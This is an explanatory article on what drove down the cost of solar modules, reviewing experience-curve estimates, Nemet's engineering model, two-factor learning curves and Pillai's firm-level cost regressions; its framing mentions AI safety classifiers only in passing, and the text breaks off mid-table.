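# What Made Solar Panels Cheap, and What It Suggests for the Cost of AI Safety

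## How solar panel costs are measured and what the experience curve leaves out

In 1975 solar modules, or panels, sold for about $115 per watt of output, in 2021 dollars, and hardly anyone outside the American space program could afford them. In October 2026 a buyer in Europe paid about 13 cents per watt. Economists and engineers have argued for decades over what brought the price down. The usual answer is experience, meaning that the industry got better at making panels by making more of them. If that is right, a government can make a young technology cheap by buying a lot of it, but if laboratory research lowered the price, the money should go to research instead. AI developers face a similar choice over safety techniques such as misuse classifiers, which block dangerous inputs and outputs but make an AI system more expensive to run.

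### From silicon to dollars per watt

About 98 percent of modules on the market use crystalline silicon, according to the *International Technology Roadmap for Photovoltaics* (ITRPV, 2026), an annual survey of manufacturers and research institutes. Chemical plants purify silicon into polysilicon, which they sell by the kilogram. Wafer makers melt the polysilicon, grow it into large crystals and saw these into thin wafers, losing some silicon as sawdust. Cell makers give each wafer an electrical junction, the internal boundary that drives a current when light strikes it, and print metal contacts, mostly silver, on its surface. Module makers wire the cells together, seal them behind glass and add an aluminum frame.

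Each of these products has its own market. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), a report for the International Renewable Energy Agency, gives average 2025 prices of $4.87 a kilogram for polysilicon, 2.6 cents per watt for wafers and 4.3 cents per watt for cells. ITRPV put the price of finished modules at 9 cents per watt at the end of that year, so roughly half of the final price is added in the last step, when cells are assembled into modules.

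The industry quotes prices per watt because buyers want power, and a square meter of one panel can yield much more of it than a square meter of another. The watts in question are those that a module delivers under standard test light of 1,000 watts per square meter, roughly full midday sun. So

dollars per watt = (cost per square meter) / (1,000 × conversion efficiency)

where conversion efficiency is the share of the incoming light energy that the module turns into electricity. A common type of module in 2025 converts 23.5 percent, which makes 235 watts per square meter, and at 9 cents a watt that square meter sells for about $21. At 13.5 percent, the figure for 2001 in Nemet (2005), in *Technical Change in Photovoltaics and the Applicability of the Learning Curve Model*, the same $21 square meter would work out at nearly 16 cents a watt. Efficiency lowers the cost of a watt even if nobody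 saves any glass, silicon or labor.

A module's cost in dollars per watt doesn't reflect how long the module lasts, and it excludes the mounting, wiring, permits and labor needed for a working installation. Dardour and colleagues put the average total cost of a large solar plant in 2025 at 67 cents per watt.

### Price is not cost

Manufacturers keep their production costs secret, so the long historical series record the prices buyers paid, and researchers (Nemet among them) use those prices as a proxy for costs. This works well enough over several decades, since no change in profit margins could account for a fall of more than 99 percent, but it can be very misleading over a few years. Competition among Chinese manufacturers cut module prices by about two thirds between 2022 and 2024, and in 2025 Chinese firms often sold modules close to or below production cost, according to Dardour and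 colleagues. ITRPV's figures show that factories could make about 1,460 gigawatts a year by the end of 2025 but shipped 706.

Prices also depend on location. *Solar Panel Prices 2026* (Fazal, 2026) reports that Chinese modules sold for 11 cents a watt in September 2026. *‘Wait-and-see’ approach driving stability in US module prices, according to Anza* (Casey, 2026) puts the median price of modules assembled in the United States at 30 cents a watt in July 2026. A gap that wide reflects trade barriers and local costs, and is unlikely to reflect a difference in engineering knowledge.

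The table gives the price and the world's cumulative capacity for selected years, from Gapminder's *Solar panel price trend* (2023).

| Year | Price (2021 dollars per watt) | Cumulative capacity (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 115.28 | 0.54 |
| 1980 | 31.88 | 8 |
| 1990 | 10.53 | 212 |
| 2000 | 5.66 | 1,103 |
| 2004 | 4.11 | 3,050 |
| 2007 | 4.56 | 8,503 |
| 2012 | 0.95 | 101,645 |
| 2016 | 0.58 | 296,112 |
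| 2021 | 0.27 | 855,162 |

Gapminder took these numbers from Our World in Data, which combines three sources. According to the notes to Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025), the figures since 2010 are based on European prices alone. *European solar module and inverter prices rose in October* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026) gives the newest European figure, €0.116 (13.2 cents) per watt for the cheapest type of module on an online marketplace. That is about 99.9 percent below the 1975 price, even before adjusting for inflation since 2021.

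The price of solar panels rose by 11 percent between 2004 and 2007, while cumulative capacity nearly tripled. It then fell by 79 percent over the next five years.

### The experience curve

On a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes, price against cumulative production comes out close to a straight line. The experience curve is the equation of that line:

C = C₀ (q/q₀)^(−b)

Here C is the cost of a unit now, q is the total quantity ever produced, C₀ and q₀ are the cost and the total at some starting date, and b sets how steep the line is. If q doubles, cost falls to 2^(−b) of its former level. The percentage drop is the learning rate:

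learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

Suppose an industry with a learning rate of 20 percent (b of about 0.32) has made 1 gigawatt of modules in total, and the modules cost $10 a watt. After one doubling of cumulative production they cost $8, after two $6.40, and after three $5.12. After ten doublings the industry has made 1,024 gigawatts, and modules cost $1.07 a watt, or 10.7 percent of the original cost. The first doubling took 1 extra gigawatt and saved $2.00 a watt, while the tenth took 512 extra gigawatts and saved 27 cents a watt.

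ITRPV calculates a learning rate of 26 percent for solar modules from 1976 to 2025. Nemet found that cumulative capacity alone accounts for 98.5 percent of the variation in price, with both on logarithmic scales. It is easy to see why the curve caught on, since it fits well, needs only two columns of data, and reduces innovation to one number that modelers can put into a climate or energy model.

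But the estimated learning rate depends a good deal on the years chosen. ITRPV gets 40.8 percent if it starts in 2006. In Gapminder's series, the end points imply about 18 percent for 1980 to 2007 and about 35 percent for 2007 to 2021. Changes in profit margins again explain some of this difference. Between 2022 and 2024, prices fell by two thirds while the world's installed capacity roughly doubled, which implies a learning rate of around 65 percent, much faster than factories actually improved.

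### Three explanations in one number

Nemet traces how the word "learning" took on a second, broader meaning. In the early studies, of which T. P. Wright's 1936 work on aircraft is the best known, it meant that workers in one plant needed fewer hours per unit as they made more units. The economist Kenneth Arrow gave the idea a formal theory in 1962. Later writers extended the curve to all manufacturing costs, and then to whole industries, but kept the word. The 26 percent learning rate quoted for solar modules uses the broad sense. It describes how price and cumulative output moved together, but doesn't show whether anyone learned anything by making modules.

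At least three processes could produce the experience curve. Learning-by-doing, in the narrow sense, is incremental improvement from repeating routine production, such as when operators break fewer wafers or technicians find better furnace settings. Economies of scale are the savings from a larger plant or larger purchases at a given time. A new company could have them on its first day if it could raise the money for a big factory. Research is deliberate work on new designs and processes, much of it in universities and government laboratories that sell no panels.

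Learning-by-doing, scale and research can be separated by imagining that only one of them changes. If the same factory ran for five more years with no new equipment or outside ideas, any saving would come from learning-by-doing. If a factory ten times as large were built tomorrow with today's know-how, the saving would come from scale. If the factories closed but the laboratories stayed open, whatever made the next factory cheaper would be research. In practice, all three grew together. Cumulative output can only rise, and plants got bigger and knowledge accumulated as it did, so on a chart of cost against cumulative output, all the savings appear to come from experience.

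Applied to an industry, the curve also assumes, implausibly, that every firm benefits fully from every other firm's output, so that a company in Germany learns as much from a wafer sawn in Japan in 1990 as the company that sawed it. The equation leaves out improvements from outside the industry. It also leaves out forgetting, although other researchers have proposed that firms lose know-how when production lapses or staff leave. In a 1984 survey of 108 learning-curve studies, which Nemet cites, Dutton and Thomas found learning rates so varied that they doubted how much experience explains. Nemet responded by dropping the curve and building an engineering model of module costs.

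### Two surveys, 28 years apart

Even when the experience curve is used only for forecasting, its results depend heavily on which price data it is fitted to. Two market surveys tracked world module prices over the same decades. Paul Maycock's survey gives a learning rate of 26 percent, and the one by the firm Strategies Unlimited gives 17 percent. Nemet used each curve to calculate when modules would reach $0.30 per watt, a middling estimate of the price they needed to compete with conventional power, if the industry grew by 15 percent a year. The result was 2039 with Maycock's data and 2067 with Strategies Unlimited's.

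The gap is so wide because the difference in rates compounds. At 15 percent growth, output doubles about every five years, so the price falls by roughly 6 percent a year on the first curve and by less than 4 percent on the second. The surveys differ most in the 1970s, when the industry was tiny, so a disagreement about the price of a few megawatts of panels shifts a forecast for the middle of this century by 28 years.

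Both dates turned out to be far too late. In Gapminder's series, which is in 2021 dollars, the price fell below 30 cents between 2020 and 2021. Because of inflation, that was a harder target than 30 cents was when Nemet wrote. The larger error was in the growth assumption. Cumulative capacity grew by about 38 percent a year from 2001 to 2021. Given the capacity actually installed, a 26 percent curve starting from the 2001 price gives about 33 cents in 2021, fairly close to the actual 27 cents, while a 17 percent curve gives 97 cents. So the 26 percent curve would have predicted the price well, but only if the forecaster had known how many panels people would buy, which itself depends on the price.

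### Why learning and a time trend look alike

The economist William Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, took up this tangle. The algebra is short, and Nordhaus (2011), in a workshop summary under the same title, goes through it with numbers. Suppose that cost falls for two reasons. One is learning, with the exponent b. The other is a steady trend of h per year that would go on whatever the industry produced. The trend stands for everything apart from learning, including research, economies of scale and ideas from other industries. Then at time t

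C = C₀ e^(−ht) (q/q₀)^(−b)

If output grows at a steady rate g, cumulative output grows at g as well, so q = q₀ e^(gt). Put that into the cost equation and it becomes

C = C₀ e^(−(h + bg)t)

Cost falls at the rate p = h + bg. An analyst can observe p and g but not h or b, and every pair of h and b that satisfies the equation fits the data equally well. Fitting an ordinary experience curve in effect sets h to zero. The estimated exponent is then p/g, which equals b + h/g, so the method attributes the whole trend to learning.

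The end points of the solar price series for 2001 to 2021 are consistent with very different learning rates. Prices fell by about 14 percent a year. A learning rate of 28 percent with no time trend would produce that fall, as would a trend of 14 percent a year with no learning, or an even split, with a learning rate of 15 percent and a trend of about 7 percent a year.

An obvious reply is that growth was never perfectly steady, so one could check whether costs fell faster when output grew faster. Nordhaus's model shows why this test misleads. Cheaper goods sell more. Let demand grow at z per year for reasons of its own, such as rising incomes, and by a further ε percent for each 1 percent fall in price:

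g = z + εp

Combine this with p = h + bg, and the exponent that an analyst would measure is

p/g = (h + bz) / (z + εh)

Nordhaus assumes a price elasticity of demand (ε) of 1, output growth of 4 percent a year from causes other than price (z), and cost declines of 1 percent a year from causes other than production (h). With no learning from production (b = 0), the measured exponent is 0.2, which corresponds to a learning rate of 13 percent. With a true exponent of 0.25, a 16 percent learning rate, the measured exponent is 0.4, a 24 percent learning rate. If b is zero and good research raises h from 1 percent to 10, prices fall by 10 percent a year, and output growth rises from 5 percent to 14 because buyers respond to the lower prices. The years of fast growth would then also be the years of fast cost reduction, as learning theory predicts, even though production did nothing to lower costs.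 Buyers of solar respond strongly to price, and Dardour and colleagues estimate ε at 1.34 worldwide for complete systems.

Nordhaus also fitted the curve to data for American business as a whole from 1948 to 2007. Cumulative output alone gave an exponent of 0.28. Adding a time trend raised it to 2.15, which would mean that costs fall by more than three quarters with each doubling of cumulative output. Across 34 industries, the estimates with and without a trend were practically unrelated, with a correlation of 0.009. Broad industries are a weak test because most of them grow slowly and smoothly, which is when the effects of output and time are hardest to separate. Solar's history has been more erratic, so it should be a better case, but an analyst still needs separate measurements of research, plant size and other factors in addition to price and output.

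If output keeps growing as before, every mixture of h and b gives the same forecast, so someone who only wants next year's price often doesn't need to separate the two. But the mixture matters a great deal to a government considering paying for extra panels. If it could double the world's cumulative output overnight, the price would drop by 28 percent, by 15 percent, or not at all, depending on which of the three readings of the 2001 to 2021 record is correct.

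## Nemet's engineering model of module costs, 1975 to 2001

Separating learning from the other causes of cheaper solar modules takes more than data on prices and output. For each year from 1975 to 2001, Nemet estimated seven quantities that an engineer could observe in a factory or on an invoice, such as the output of an average plant or the price of a kilogram of polysilicon. He calculated how much each year's change in each quantity should have reduced the cost of a module. He then asked what had caused the quantities to change, and whether experience in making modules was a major cause.

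Nemet described the model in his 2005 report, in *Beyond the learning curve* (*Energy Policy*, 2006), and in a working paper of November 2006. The working paper revises a few inputs, changing the 1975 yield from 80 to 87 percent, for example, but the main results stay the same.

### Seven formulas

Each formula gives the change in cost per watt, from one year to the next, that would follow if only one factor had moved. For conversion efficiency it is

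change in cost = last year's cost × (old efficiency / new efficiency − 1)

In 1979 modules cost $25.30 a watt (Nemet gives all prices in 2002 dollars), and the average module converted 8.0 percent of light into electricity. Raising that to 8.2 percent would have saved 62 cents a watt. The same proportional improvement in a later year, when modules cost $5 a watt, would have saved 12 cents. Efficiency reached 13.5 percent in 2001. If the whole gain had come in 1979, it would have saved $10.31 a watt, or 41 percent. Nemet adds up the savings year by year and gets $6.50 a watt, because much of the improvement came after other changes had already made modules cheaper.

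The formula for plant size is

change in cost = last year's cost × ((new plant size / old plant size)^(−0.18) − 1)

where plant size is the yearly output of an average factory. With an exponent of 0.18, doubling the plant cuts the cost per watt by 11.7 percent, and a tenfold increase cuts it by 34 percent. The average plant made 125 kilowatts of modules a year in 1979 and 14 megawatts in 2001, which is 112 times as much. Since 112^(−0.18) is 0.43, a watt from the larger plant should cost 57 percent less. In a single step that would have been worth $14.48 a watt, and the yearly savings add up to $9.22.

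Nemet calculates the cost of silicon per watt by multiplying the amount used by its price. In 1979, a watt took 28 grams at $131 a kilogram, which cost $3.67. At the 2001 price of $25 a kilogram, the same 28 grams would have cost 70 cents. The silicon price formula holds the grams fixed and changes the price, while the silicon use formula holds the price fixed and changes the grams.

The yield formula has the same form as the efficiency formula, because a factory that throws away a cracked module has already paid for nearly everything in it. Raising the yield from 88 to 92 percent cuts the cost by about 4 percent. Larger wafers save money on steps done once per wafer, such as forming the electrical junction and testing. Nemet estimates that these steps make up a tenth of the cost of assembling cells and modules, and that assembly makes up 40 percent of the total, so wafer size can affect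 only 4 percent of the total cost. The seventh factor is the share of modules that use polycrystalline wafers, which manufacturers cut from a block of many small crystals instead of a single large one. These modules cost about 10 percent less, so when their market share rose from zero to half, the average cost fell by about 5 percent.

### Before and after 1980

Nemet splits the record at 1980. By then, solar modules were used mainly on the ground rather than on satellites. Worldwide government spending on solar research peaked that year at $370 million and then declined, while Japan and other countries began to subsidize commercial sales. The table gives the working paper's figures. Its column for 1975 to 1979 is the paper's totals for the whole span minus those for the later period.

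| Factor | 1975 | 1979 | 2001 | Saving 1975–79 ($ per watt) | Saving 1980–2001 ($ per watt) | Share of 1980–2001 fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant size (per year) | 76 kW | 125 kW | 14 MW | 4.32 | 9.22 | 43% |
| Efficiency | 6.3% | 8.0% | 13.5% | 11.47 | 6.50 | 30% |
| Silicon price (per kg) | $300 | $131 | $25 | 5.07 | 2.67 | 12% |
| Wafer size | 37 cm² | 48 cm² | 180 cm² | 0.52 | 0.64 | 3% |
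| Silicon use (per watt) | 30 g | 28 g | 18 g | 0.44 | 0.62 | 3% |
| Yield | 87% | 88% | 92% | 0.44 | 0.43 | 2% |
| Polycrystalline share | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0.00 | 0.38 | 2% |
| Unexplained | | | | 26.48 | 1.16 | 5% |
| Total fall in price | | | | 48.74 | 21.62 | 100% |

The model fits the later period very well. Module costs fell from $25.30 to $3.68 a watt, and the seven factors account for all but $1.16 of the drop. Each factor's share doesn't depend much on calculating the changes year by year. Comparing only the start and end values, on a logarithmic scale, gives 44 percent for plant size and 27 percent for efficiency.

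In the first four years, module costs fell from about $74 to $25.30 a watt. That drop is more than two thirds of the whole decline in dollars, and the seven factors leave 54 percent of it unexplained.

### A change of customers

Nemet estimates that a change in who was buying modules accounts for $22 a watt, most of the unexplained amount. Satellites took 96 percent of the market in 1974 and 36 percent by 1979. A satellite module sold for about two and a half times the price of a ground module. At that ratio, the average price would be 2.44 times the ground price with the 1974 mix of buyers and 1.54 times with the 1979 mix. The average therefore drops by 37 percent even if neither kind of module gets any cheaper.

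Part of the difference between satellite and ground modules was quality. Space on a rocket is tight, so satellite builders wanted as many watts as possible from each square meter. Makers of ground modules could use the whole wafer, including the edges, where defects are common, and could polish the glass cover chemically instead of grinding it to an optical finish. Some of the earliest ground modules used cells that had failed inspection for space. The Vanguard satellite program required modules to run for 20 years without maintenance, while ground modules of the mid-1970s lasted six months to two years. By 1985 the average life of a ground module had risen to 10 years, and in 1999 a leading manufacturer extended its warranty to 25 years. Cost per watt doesn't account for these differences in quality, so some of its drop in the 1970s reflects a worse product.

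The rest was probably profit. A satellite operator with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake would pay almost any price for reliable power, unlike the owner of a navigation buoy. Competition also grew. Only two American firms sold ground modules up to 1975. By 1978 about 20 firms sold modules, and the top three held 77 percent of the market. By 1983 there were dozens, and the top three held half. Nemet can't say how much of the satellite premium was profit and how much was the cost of better modules, and the data don't seem to allow an estimate.

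His last explanation is standardization. In the early 1970s the American space program was nearly the only customer, and it ordered custom panels, such as those for the Skylab space station. As the number of customers grew, manufacturers made standard products in larger runs. The American government helped with this. Christensen (1985), in *Electricity from Photovoltaic Solar Cells*, describes the project that the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, a NASA center in California, began in 1975 to make modules for use on the ground. Its targets were an efficiency of 10 percent, a 20-year life and a price of 50 cents a watt in 1975 dollars. The laboratory wrote specifications and tested the modules that companies designed and built to meet them. *Progress in the performance of terrestrial solar cell modules* reports that the project's early purchases came to about 400 kilowatts, in four batches, when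 an average plant made around 100 kilowatts a year.

In an experience curve that starts in 1975, the effect of a change of customers looks like technical progress. That helps explain why the curve flattened around 1980 and why forecasts from the 1970s predicted faster progress than the industry achieved.

### Where learning-by-doing comes in

Nemet asks whether experience in making modules could have caused the change in each factor after 1980.

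Purified silicon became cheaper because suppliers to the microchip industry improved their process. The solar industry bought less than 15 percent of the world's purified silicon in those years and purified none of its own, so the price would have fallen even if solar manufacturers had never made a module.

Efficiency improved mostly through research. Using data from *Progress in U.S. Photovoltaics* (2003), Nemet counted 16 occasions since 1980 when a laboratory cell beat every earlier result. Companies that manufactured cells for sale set six of these records, and universities and government laboratories, which had almost no production to learn from, set the other ten. Laboratory efficiencies also rose quickly from 1983 to 1990, after governments around the world had spent an unprecedented $1.5 billion on solar research over five years. A later review, Nemet's *Solar Photovoltaics* (2012),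 cites a separate list of 17 breakthroughs between the 1940s and the early 1990s, most of them from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s, when research spending was highest.

The count of efficiency records is decent evidence that research mattered, but weaker evidence that learning mattered little. It gives a gain of a tenth of a percentage point the same weight as a gain of two points. The records also belong to cells of a few watts, and manufacturers still had to turn those cells into large modules that would survive outdoors. Nemet allows that experience may have helped with that step, but he has no measure of it.

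Plant size, the largest factor, depended on expected sales and on firms' willingness to risk the money. Nemet points to companies that expanded with little manufacturing experience. Mitsubishi Electric went from almost no production in 1997 to 12 megawatts in 2000, although it had worked on solar research and satellite cells for decades. The German firm Q-Cells opened a 12-megawatt line in 2001 and was making 50 megawatts two years later. These cases show that a firm can build a big plant without manufacturing experience of its own, but not that the industry could have done without such experience, because a newcomer can hire engineers from older firms and buy machines whose makers learned from earlier customers. The examples also come from the end of the period or after it. The plants that grew from kilowatts to megawatts in the 1980s would be a better test, but Nemet has no firm-level evidence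 on them.

Learning-by-doing contributed most clearly to four smaller factors, which together explain about 10 percent of the fall in cost after 1980. Operators broke fewer wafers, grew larger crystals and lost less silicon as sawdust, though the wire saws that helped reduce the sawdust came from the makers of radial tires. The fourth factor was casting polycrystalline blocks, a new process that drew only partly on know-how from the older method of growing single crystals.

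Nemet concludes that experience curves overstate the improvement that deployment alone will bring. A government that subsidizes buyers can still lower costs through scale, even without any learning on the factory floor, if big plants need big markets. But the saving would then depend on how large the market is now and how large investors expect it to become, not on the total number of panels ever made.

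### Why the curve fits anyway

The experience curve still fits the prices with an R-squared, or share of the variation explained, of 0.985. Nemet finds no contradiction in this. World cumulative capacity grew 138-fold between 1980 and 2000 in the Our World in Data series, and the average plant size in Nemet's data grew 112-fold between 1979 and 2001. Quantities that rise together like this can stand in for each other in a regression, which helps explain why the curve fits so well.

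If plant size were the only thing that lowered costs, an exponent of 0.18 on plant size would look like an exponent of about 0.17 on cumulative capacity. That is an apparent learning rate of 11 percent, even with no learning. Adding the improvement in efficiency raises the apparent rate to nearly 18 percent. The actual fall in price over those years corresponds to roughly 24 percent, so economies of scale and research, most of it public, could together produce most of the experience curve. The curve's good fit to the data isn't evidence against this, because learning would produce almost the same line. Separating the two explanations would require a period when plants grew while cumulative capacity barely changed, or the reverse, and the solar industry has never had one.

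### Weak points

Nemet uses prices to measure costs. He thinks profit margins may have fallen from between 30 and 50 percent in the early years to almost nothing by 2001, in which case the true learning rate is 3 to 5 percentage points lower than prices suggest. Falling margins would also undermine the neat result for 1980 to 2001. If 30 percent of the 1979 price was profit, a watt cost $17.71 to make, and plant size and efficiency alone would account for 87 percent of the fall in cost on a logarithmic scale, instead of 71 percent. That would leave only 13 percent for silicon and the other factors, so either margins had already shrunk by 1979 or the model overstates the effect of plant size or efficiency.

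The estimate for plant size is more likely to be wrong. Nemet took the exponent of 0.18 from a study of semiconductor manufacturing, chosen as the industry most like solar, rather than estimating it from solar factories. Other studies of large solar plants use values from 0.07 to 0.20. At 0.07, plant size would explain about 17 percent of the fall in price, less than efficiency does, and about a third of the fall would be unexplained. Nemet defends a value near the top of the range by arguing that small early plants had more to gain from growing than the large plants in those studies. That is reasonable, but Nemet does not support it with a measurement.

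Nemet also applies the exponent to the entire cost of a module, including materials, though a larger factory doesn't necessarily use less material per module. *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) applies scale only to costs other than materials, among other changes, and attributes 8 percent of the cost decline between 1980 and 2001 to plant size.

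Nemet leaves out glass, plastic, aluminum and every other material except silicon, because they are far cheaper. Glass does cost much less per kilogram than purified silicon, but a module contains much more of it. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that materials other than silicon made up 32 percent of a module's cost in 1980. Savings on these materials have no line in Nemet's table, so they end up in the unexplained residual or, if the plant-size exponent is too high, under plant size. A small residual is therefore weaker support for the model than it appears, because an omission and an overestimate can cancel out.

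The figures for silicon use look doubtful as well. Between 1975 and 2001, wafers thinned from 500 to 250 micrometers and the saw cut between them narrowed from 250 to 190, which saved 41 percent of the silicon in each square meter. Efficiency more than doubled over the same years. Together, these changes should have cut silicon use per watt by about 73 percent, but in Nemet's figures it fell by 40 percent, from 30 grams to 18. If the 2001 figure is right, a watt in 1975 needed about 66 grams, and the silicon in it cost nearly $20 instead of $9. Wasteful use of expensive silicon may therefore account for part of what is unexplained about the 1970s.

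The model did badly as a forecast. Nemet asked how cheap crystalline silicon modules could be in 2050 if the world installed 30 terawatts of them, about as much power as he thought the world could need for all purposes. He assumed an efficiency of 25 percent, thinner wafers and larger plants, with silicon prices and yield unchanged, and got 63 cents a watt. That is about 95 cents in 2021 dollars, and the price reached 95 cents in 2012, when the world had installed a tenth of a terawatt. Nemet also judged that a price of 10 cents would require new materials, such as thin films or organic compounds, but crystalline silicon modules sold for 9 cents at the end of 2025. Evidently, factors other than those that had brought the price down to $3.68 could also lower it. The model held silicon prices fixed and left out most other materials, so it could not predict savings on either.

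## Regression studies: two-factor curves and Pillai's fifteen manufacturers

Nemet's results depend on weights he picked in advance, such as the exponent of 0.18 for plant size. Most economists would rather estimate them by regression, a statistical method that finds the weights with which a set of variables best fits the observed costs. Each weight, or coefficient, is the percentage change in cost that goes with a 1 percent change in one variable while the others stay the same. An ordinary experience curve is a regression with cumulative output as its only variable. Economists have added research spending, silicon prices, plant size and the manufacturer's home country, and cumulative output usually explains less with each addition.

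### Research as a second factor

A two-factor learning curve multiplies the experience curve by a second power law:

C = Y × q^(−a) × K^(−b)

Here q is cumulative output again, Y is a constant, and K is the knowledge stock, a running total of past research spending. Spending enters K only after a lag, because a laboratory result takes years to reach a factory. K also shrinks by a fixed percentage each year, because knowledge about abandoned designs loses its value. So

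K next year = K this year × (1 − depreciation rate) + research spending some years ago

The coefficient b gives a learning rate for research, just as a gives one for output.

Kobos, Erickson and Drennen (2006), in *Technological learning and renewable energy costs*, fitted this curve to world module prices and government research budgets from 1975 to 2000. In their main estimate, which assumes a three-year lag and 10 percent annual depreciation, cost falls by 18.4 percent with each doubling of output and 14.3 percent with each doubling of the knowledge stock, so doubling both would cut it by 30 percent. They call the first figure learning by doing, in the broad sense that includes economies of scale.

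They took the lag and the depreciation rate from earlier studies and tried 12 other combinations as a check. The table gives five of the 13 versions. A negative figure means cost rises.

| Lag (years) | Depreciation per year | Cost fall per doubling of output | Cost fall per doubling of knowledge stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 16.1% | 25.9% |
| 3 | 0% | 13.1% | 18.2% |
| 3 | 10% | 18.4% | 14.3% |
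| 4 | 10% | 17.0% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 10% | −16.3% | 4.5% |

All 13 versions account for about 99 percent of the variation in price, so fit is no basis for choosing among them. But whether output or research appears to have mattered more depends on the version, and with a lag of five years, making more modules appears to raise their price.

The two explanatory variables are nearly the same series. Without depreciation, the knowledge stock can only grow, as cumulative output does. With a three-year lag and no depreciation, each series predicts about 95 percent of the variation in the other. Depreciation of 10 percent lowers that to 89 percent, just under the 90 percent limit that Kobos and colleagues accept. This is the only version that passes all their statistical tests. It passes largely because depreciation makes the research series look less like the output series, so its passing isn't evidence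 that solar knowledge decays by 10 percent a year. Even in this version, the standard error is compatible with a learning rate for research of anywhere from about 3 to 24 percent.

Other studies of solar have the same problem. Kobos and colleagues list five pairs of learning rates from four of these studies, ranging from 16.6 to 25 percent for output and from 9 to 36 percent for research. Two pairs come from one study, which found either 16.6 percent for output and 36 percent for research, or 25 percent for output and 9 percent for research. Jamasb (2007) estimated two-factor curves for a range of power technologies, along with equations for how widely each technology spread. Estimating both is one way to deal with the feedback from price to sales that Nordhaus described. Research generally had the higher learning rate.

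The studies agree more that the ordinary experience curve overstates the effect of output. de La Tour, Glachant and Ménière (2013), in *Predicting the costs of photovoltaic solar modules in 2020*, compared curves that used cumulative production, a research stock, and the prices of silicon and silver. Samadi (2018), in *The experience curve theory and its application*, reports that they also reviewed earlier solar studies and found considerably lower learning rates in those that included other variables. A difference of a few percentage points can matter a great deal to a government. Samadi cites a 2000 International Energy Agency estimate that solar would need $40 billion of extra spending to become competitive at a learning rate of 22 percent, and $120 billion at 18 percent.

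### The polysilicon shortage

A shortage of polysilicon was the main cause of the rise in module prices between 2004 and 2007, which neither output nor research explains. Pillai and Cruz (2013), in *Source of Cost Reduction in Solar Photovoltaics*, trace the shortage to new subsidies for solar power in many countries, which raised world shipments of panels from 1,786 megawatts in 2005 to 7,056 in 2008. Until then a handful of chemical companies had purified most of the world's polysilicon, and a new plant takes more than two years to build, so the price shot up. Existing producers then expanded and new ones entered, and by 2011 polysilicon cost about as much as it had in 2005.

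The solar industry was a minor buyer of purified silicon in Nemet's period, but by 2005 it had grown enough to raise the price of silicon, so for about three years, selling more panels made each one more expensive to produce. According to Glenk (2021), module prices had almost returned to the path of a 20 percent learning rate by the end of 2010.

An ordinary experience curve implies that an industry learned nothing if its prices stayed flat while output boomed. Yu, van Sark and Alsema (2011), in *Unraveling the photovoltaic technology learning curve*, argued that expensive inputs had hidden the industry's learning. They added input prices, such as that of silicon, and the effects of scale to the curve as separate variables, and found that learning had continued while module prices stood still. If expensive silicon hid learning before 2008, falling silicon prices must have exaggerated it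 afterwards, when the experience curve looked unusually steep. Helveston, He and Davidson (2022), in *Quantifying the cost savings of global solar photovoltaic supply chains*, also included material prices in their curve, along with installed capacity, and estimated that a global market for modules had saved American installers $24 billion.

### Costs from company accounts

All of these studies of solar rely on prices. Pillai (2015), in *Drivers of cost reduction in solar photovoltaics*, instead used production costs for 15 leading makers of crystalline silicon panels between 2005 and 2012. For each firm and year, Pillai took the cost of goods sold from annual reports and stock exchange filings and divided it by the watts shipped. This measure includes materials, factory labor, utilities and equipment depreciation, but not research, marketing or administration. Few cost data exist for earlier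 years. Six oil companies and Japanese conglomerates made 63 percent of the world's solar cells in 2004, and none of them published its solar costs separately.

Some firms started late or dropped out, which leaves 99 observations. The sample covers 13 percent of world production in 2005 and 38 percent in 2012. Firms advertise the best efficiency their laboratories have reached, so Pillai used independent tests of the panels on sale, weighted by how many of each the firm sold in California. The table shows averages across firms. Its last column is the average investment per firm multiplied by the number of firms, so those figures are approximate.

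| Year | Cost (2011 dollars per watt) | Conversion efficiency | Polysilicon use (grams per watt) | Plant size (megawatts per year) | Investment by all firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 3.3 | 12.4% | 10.0 | 52 | $0.4 billion |
| 2008 | 3.5 | 13.5% | 7.0 | 243 | $2.9 billion |
| 2011 | 1.5 | 14.5% | 6.1 | 845 | $4.1 billion |
| 2012 | 0.9 | 15.1% | 5.2 | 1,115 | $1.4 billion |

The first two rows support Yu and colleagues. A watt cost slightly more to make in 2008 than in 2005, although it used 30 percent less silicon and the panels were more efficient.

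The accounts also show that prices were a misleading guide to production costs at the end of the period. The average gross margin, the share of the price left after production costs, stayed between 17 and 22 percent through 2010, then fell to 11 percent in 2011 and 2 percent in 2012. Reichelstein and Sahoo (2016) put the drop in module prices in 2011 at 40 percent, while production costs in Pillai's sample fell by about 17 percent that year. Reichelstein and Sahoo note that industry analysts blamed part of the steep price declines on too many factories.

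### What happens to learning and scale

Pillai first related cost to one variable at a time. Cost fell 19 percent with each doubling of the industry's cumulative output, 16 percent with each doubling of a firm's own cumulative output, and 22 percent with each doubling of plant size. From these figures, one could conclude that experience or scale had made panels cheap.

Pillai then put the variables into one regression with the price of polysilicon, the grams used per watt, conversion efficiency, the firms' combined yearly investment, and whether the firm was Chinese. Learning and plant size both lost statistical significance, meaning that their estimated effects could no longer be distinguished from chance, and the coefficient on cumulative output changed sign. The other variables stayed significant, and the share of the variation explained rose from about 65 percent with output alone to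 93 percent. Using a firm's own cumulative output or current production instead made little difference.

In an earlier version of the study, Pillai and Cruz explain how the false association could arise. Polysilicon became cheaper while subsidies were rapidly expanding output. Chinese firms with low costs were also growing quickly, so large producers with big plants tended to have low costs. Investment rose with production too. When Pillai and Cruz used prices in place of costs, they got nearly the same results, except that efficiency had no measurable effect. Buyers pay extra for efficient panels, which need less roof space and mounting hardware, and this offsets the saving in production cost.

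### Splitting the yearly fall in cost

Pillai calculated each factor's contribution by multiplying its coefficient by its average yearly growth. Polysilicon use, for instance, fell by about 9 percent a year and had a coefficient of 0.52, so it contributed roughly 5 percentage points of the 20.9 percent yearly fall in average cost. The yearly rates are logarithmic, so the contributions can be added together.

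| Factor | Contribution (points per year) | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Polysilicon price | 7.0 | 33.5% |
| Industry investment | 5.3 | 25.4% |
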